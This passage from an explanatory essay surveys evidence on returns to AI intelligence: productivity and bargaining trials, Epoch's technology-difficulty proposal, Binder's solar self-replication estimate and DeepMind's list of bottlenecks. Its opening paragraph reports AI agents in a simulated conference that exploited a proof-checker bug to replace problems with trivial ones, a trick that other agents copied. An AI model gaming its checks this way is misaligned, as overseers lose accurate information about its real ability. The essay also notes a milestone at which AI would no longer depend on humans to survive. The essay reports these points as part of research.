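The outcome must also be hard to fake. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Anyone who saw only the checker's results would have thought the agents were getting better at mathematics.

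### Trials with workers, traders and programmers

The trial in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) is the closest thing to such a test so far. More than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts did realistic tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly gave each of them one of 13 language models or none, and experienced professionals graded the work. Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Each year of progress in the models was associated with an 8% cut in the time a task took.

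Increasing the computing power used to train a model had a small effect. A tenfold increase cut task time by 6.3%, so halving the time in this way would take

ln 0.5 / ln 0.937 ≈ 10.7

tenfold increases. In a similar trial with 300 translators, Merali (2024), in an earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that a tenfold increase made them 12.3% faster. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, either because the skilled ones had less room to improve or because the models had less to teach them.

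The 2025 trial also showed signs of a bottleneck. The quality of the models' output rose with computing power when they worked alone, but the quality of the work people finished with them stayed the same from one generation to the next. Merali concludes that the users were limiting what the models could contribute. The pay scheme may have played a part, because a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5. But the average grade was well below 5, which left many participants with a reason to do better.

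A later trial could compare people's work with work that the models submit directly, and test whether the speed gains continue. If task time keeps falling by 8% a year, it will drop by a further 34% over another five years. Someone who expects a ceiling should predict a smaller drop, and someone who expects accelerating returns should predict a larger one.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured bargaining, where the outcome is a price. Each of 69 employees received $100, and AI agents negotiated over their belongings in four parallel markets, one of which led to real exchanges. In two of the other markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which were substantial differences given the median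 price of $12.

The advantage seems to have depended on the opponent. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from other Opus agents, although the items were not all the same. Two models are also too few to show whether the relationship between capability and advantage is linear. The most worrying result is that people rated Haiku's deals just as fair as Opus's, because people who don't notice they are losing have no reason to stop trading.

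Estimates for programming are larger and less reliable. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up from AI at 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the effect. Their tools, computing power and working habits were not held fixed between surveys, so the results don't isolate the effect of better models.

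Other series control conditions better, but the outcomes they measure are less practical. FutureEval gives forecasters the same questions, Leela's games fix the handicap exactly, and the persuasion trials compare models of different sizes.

### Epoch's proposal: choose one technology

No trial can yet test whether AI could build the technologies that feature in the boldest predictions. JS Denain and Anson Ho propose studying these by calculation in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI published in July. They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Denain and Ho argue that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult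 such inventions are. They suggest three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it concretely. An example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward.
2. State what the AIs can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

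Repeating the third step with more capable AIs would give a curve of returns to intelligence on paper. Denain and Ho prefer this to forecasting economic growth, because even a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether AIs could build a particular weapon.

### Solar panels that last one year

Denain and Ho could think of only one public example, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates how quickly a solar power system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. The key quantity is the *energy payback time*, the time the system takes to generate the energy needed to build it.

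Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, because most of their material is there to help them survive decades outdoors. Binder's panels need to last only one year. They are thin plastic films containing two light-absorbing layers, and robots roll them out on the ground and staple them down. Including batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system takes about 900,000 joules to build per watt of average power delivered. A watt is one joule per second, so the system generates the energy used to build it in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. If all the energy went into building more of the system, it could double every 10.4 × ln 2 ≈ 7 days.

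Factories take energy to build too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so they have not yet made enough panels to spread that cost thinly. In Binder's model, growth at a rate of *λ* per day adds 154*λ* days to the payback time. The fastest possible growth satisfies

*λ*(10.4 + 154*λ*) = 1,

which gives *λ* ≈ 0.054 and a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in production and construction raise this to 16. Across four designs, the fastest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if transport adds 12 days at every link in the supply chain.

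Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making each material, and reaching that minimum would cut the payback time from 10.4 days to 3.4. Even a superintelligence could therefore gain at most another factor of three without changing the design, far less than the gain from designing for a short life.

The estimate covers how fast the system could spread, but not how long AIs would need to develop it. Binder allows for decades of engineering progress and does not vary the AIs' ability, so the calculation completes only part of the third step. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design requires it to last a year. Binder also thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips might take longer to reproduce than the power supply. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, had already examined robot production, using factory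 construction times and the supply of parts.

The first three parts of Binder's series estimated economy-wide growth from data on US industry. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that such data imply a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The Industrial Explosion* had earlier reached a similar figure for robots and factories using current physical technology. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that such analyses show rapid growth is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

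A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* suggests a milestone that both sides could forecast: the point at which AI systems could keep their power plants running, repair their equipment, mine quartz and make more chips even if every human died of a plague. This milestone would come late, but it is concrete, and an AI that reached it would no longer depend on human cooperation to survive.

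### Google DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

Most of Epoch's proposal takes the AIs' ability as given. Genewein and colleagues ask what might stop AI from reaching such ability in the first place. In their Google DeepMind report, which first appeared in June 2026, they list seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence, with what might overcome each:

| Possible bottleneck | What might overcome it |
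|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations and data that AI systems generate themselves |
| Money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient systems and new infrastructure |
| Today's neural networks are not enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | AI researchers that choose better experiments |
| AI cannot form new concepts from raw data | Learning through interaction, or large groups of AIs |
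| Nobody can evaluate superhuman work well enough | AI that helps people design tests and give feedback |
| People deliberately slow AI down | Economic and military competition |

They consider the importance of each bottleneck an open question. For example, sustaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with enough chips could start 18 times as many AI researchers within hours. If effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, the same budget could run 18 times as many after about 15 months. The additional researchers would get more thinking done, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

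In the report, Genewein and colleagues pose several research questions directly about the returns to intelligence. They ask which obstacles to science and technology would remain if intellectual work became cheap and fully automated. They also ask how a group's ability grows as it adds more AIs, and for which kinds of task. A further question is whether anyone can predict what a superintelligence will be able to do. They doubt that theory alone will answer this, because for many problems it may be impossible to tell how well an approximate method works without building and running it.

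Researchers could test whether more intelligent systems are better at forming new concepts by holding the evidence fixed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes asking whether an AI system could discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. Researchers could train successively better models on the same old texts and record which discoveries each one makes. They would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data, and the limited supply of old text might make the models perform worse for reasons unrelated to their ability to form concepts.

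### A threshold above the tested range

A believer in superintelligence can object that all such tests involve systems that are not superintelligent. Some options may open only above a certain level of intelligence, as rocketry is possible for humans but not for chimpanzees. In that case, even a long plateau in returns today would not rule out a sudden jump later.

Some thresholds that look sudden are predictable. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If each step works 50% of the time, the whole plan works 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step, the plan works 11% of the time, at 90%, 35%, and at 99%, 90%. Researchers who counted only completed plans would see a sudden jump that they could have predicted by measuring the separate steps. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some apparent jumps in AI ability may similarly result from how researchers score the tests. Trials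 should therefore record partial progress as well as final success.

Measuring individual steps does not help with an option nobody has thought of, because nobody knows which steps to measure. Denain and Ho acknowledge that predicting a superintelligence's actions may be like a chess beginner predicting a grandmaster's moves. They suggest starting with a lower bound on what it could do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs probably could not, the two sides can argue about which additional ability would make the difference.

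A threshold may still exist that these methods cannot detect. But if theories with and without a threshold predict the same results for every weaker system, the successes and failures of those systems are not evidence either way. The claim that a threshold exists needs other support, such as a mechanism that explains what becomes possible and at what level of intelligence.

Theory can support a prediction before anyone is able to test it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for a rocket's motion to argue that liquid fuel, unlike gunpowder, could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Denain and Ho, who give this example, acknowledge that they selected successful predictions and that the full record might look much worse. A sceptic who expects a ceiling just beyond the tested range also needs theoretical support, such as a proof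 or a physical limit like the minimum energy in Binder's calculation.
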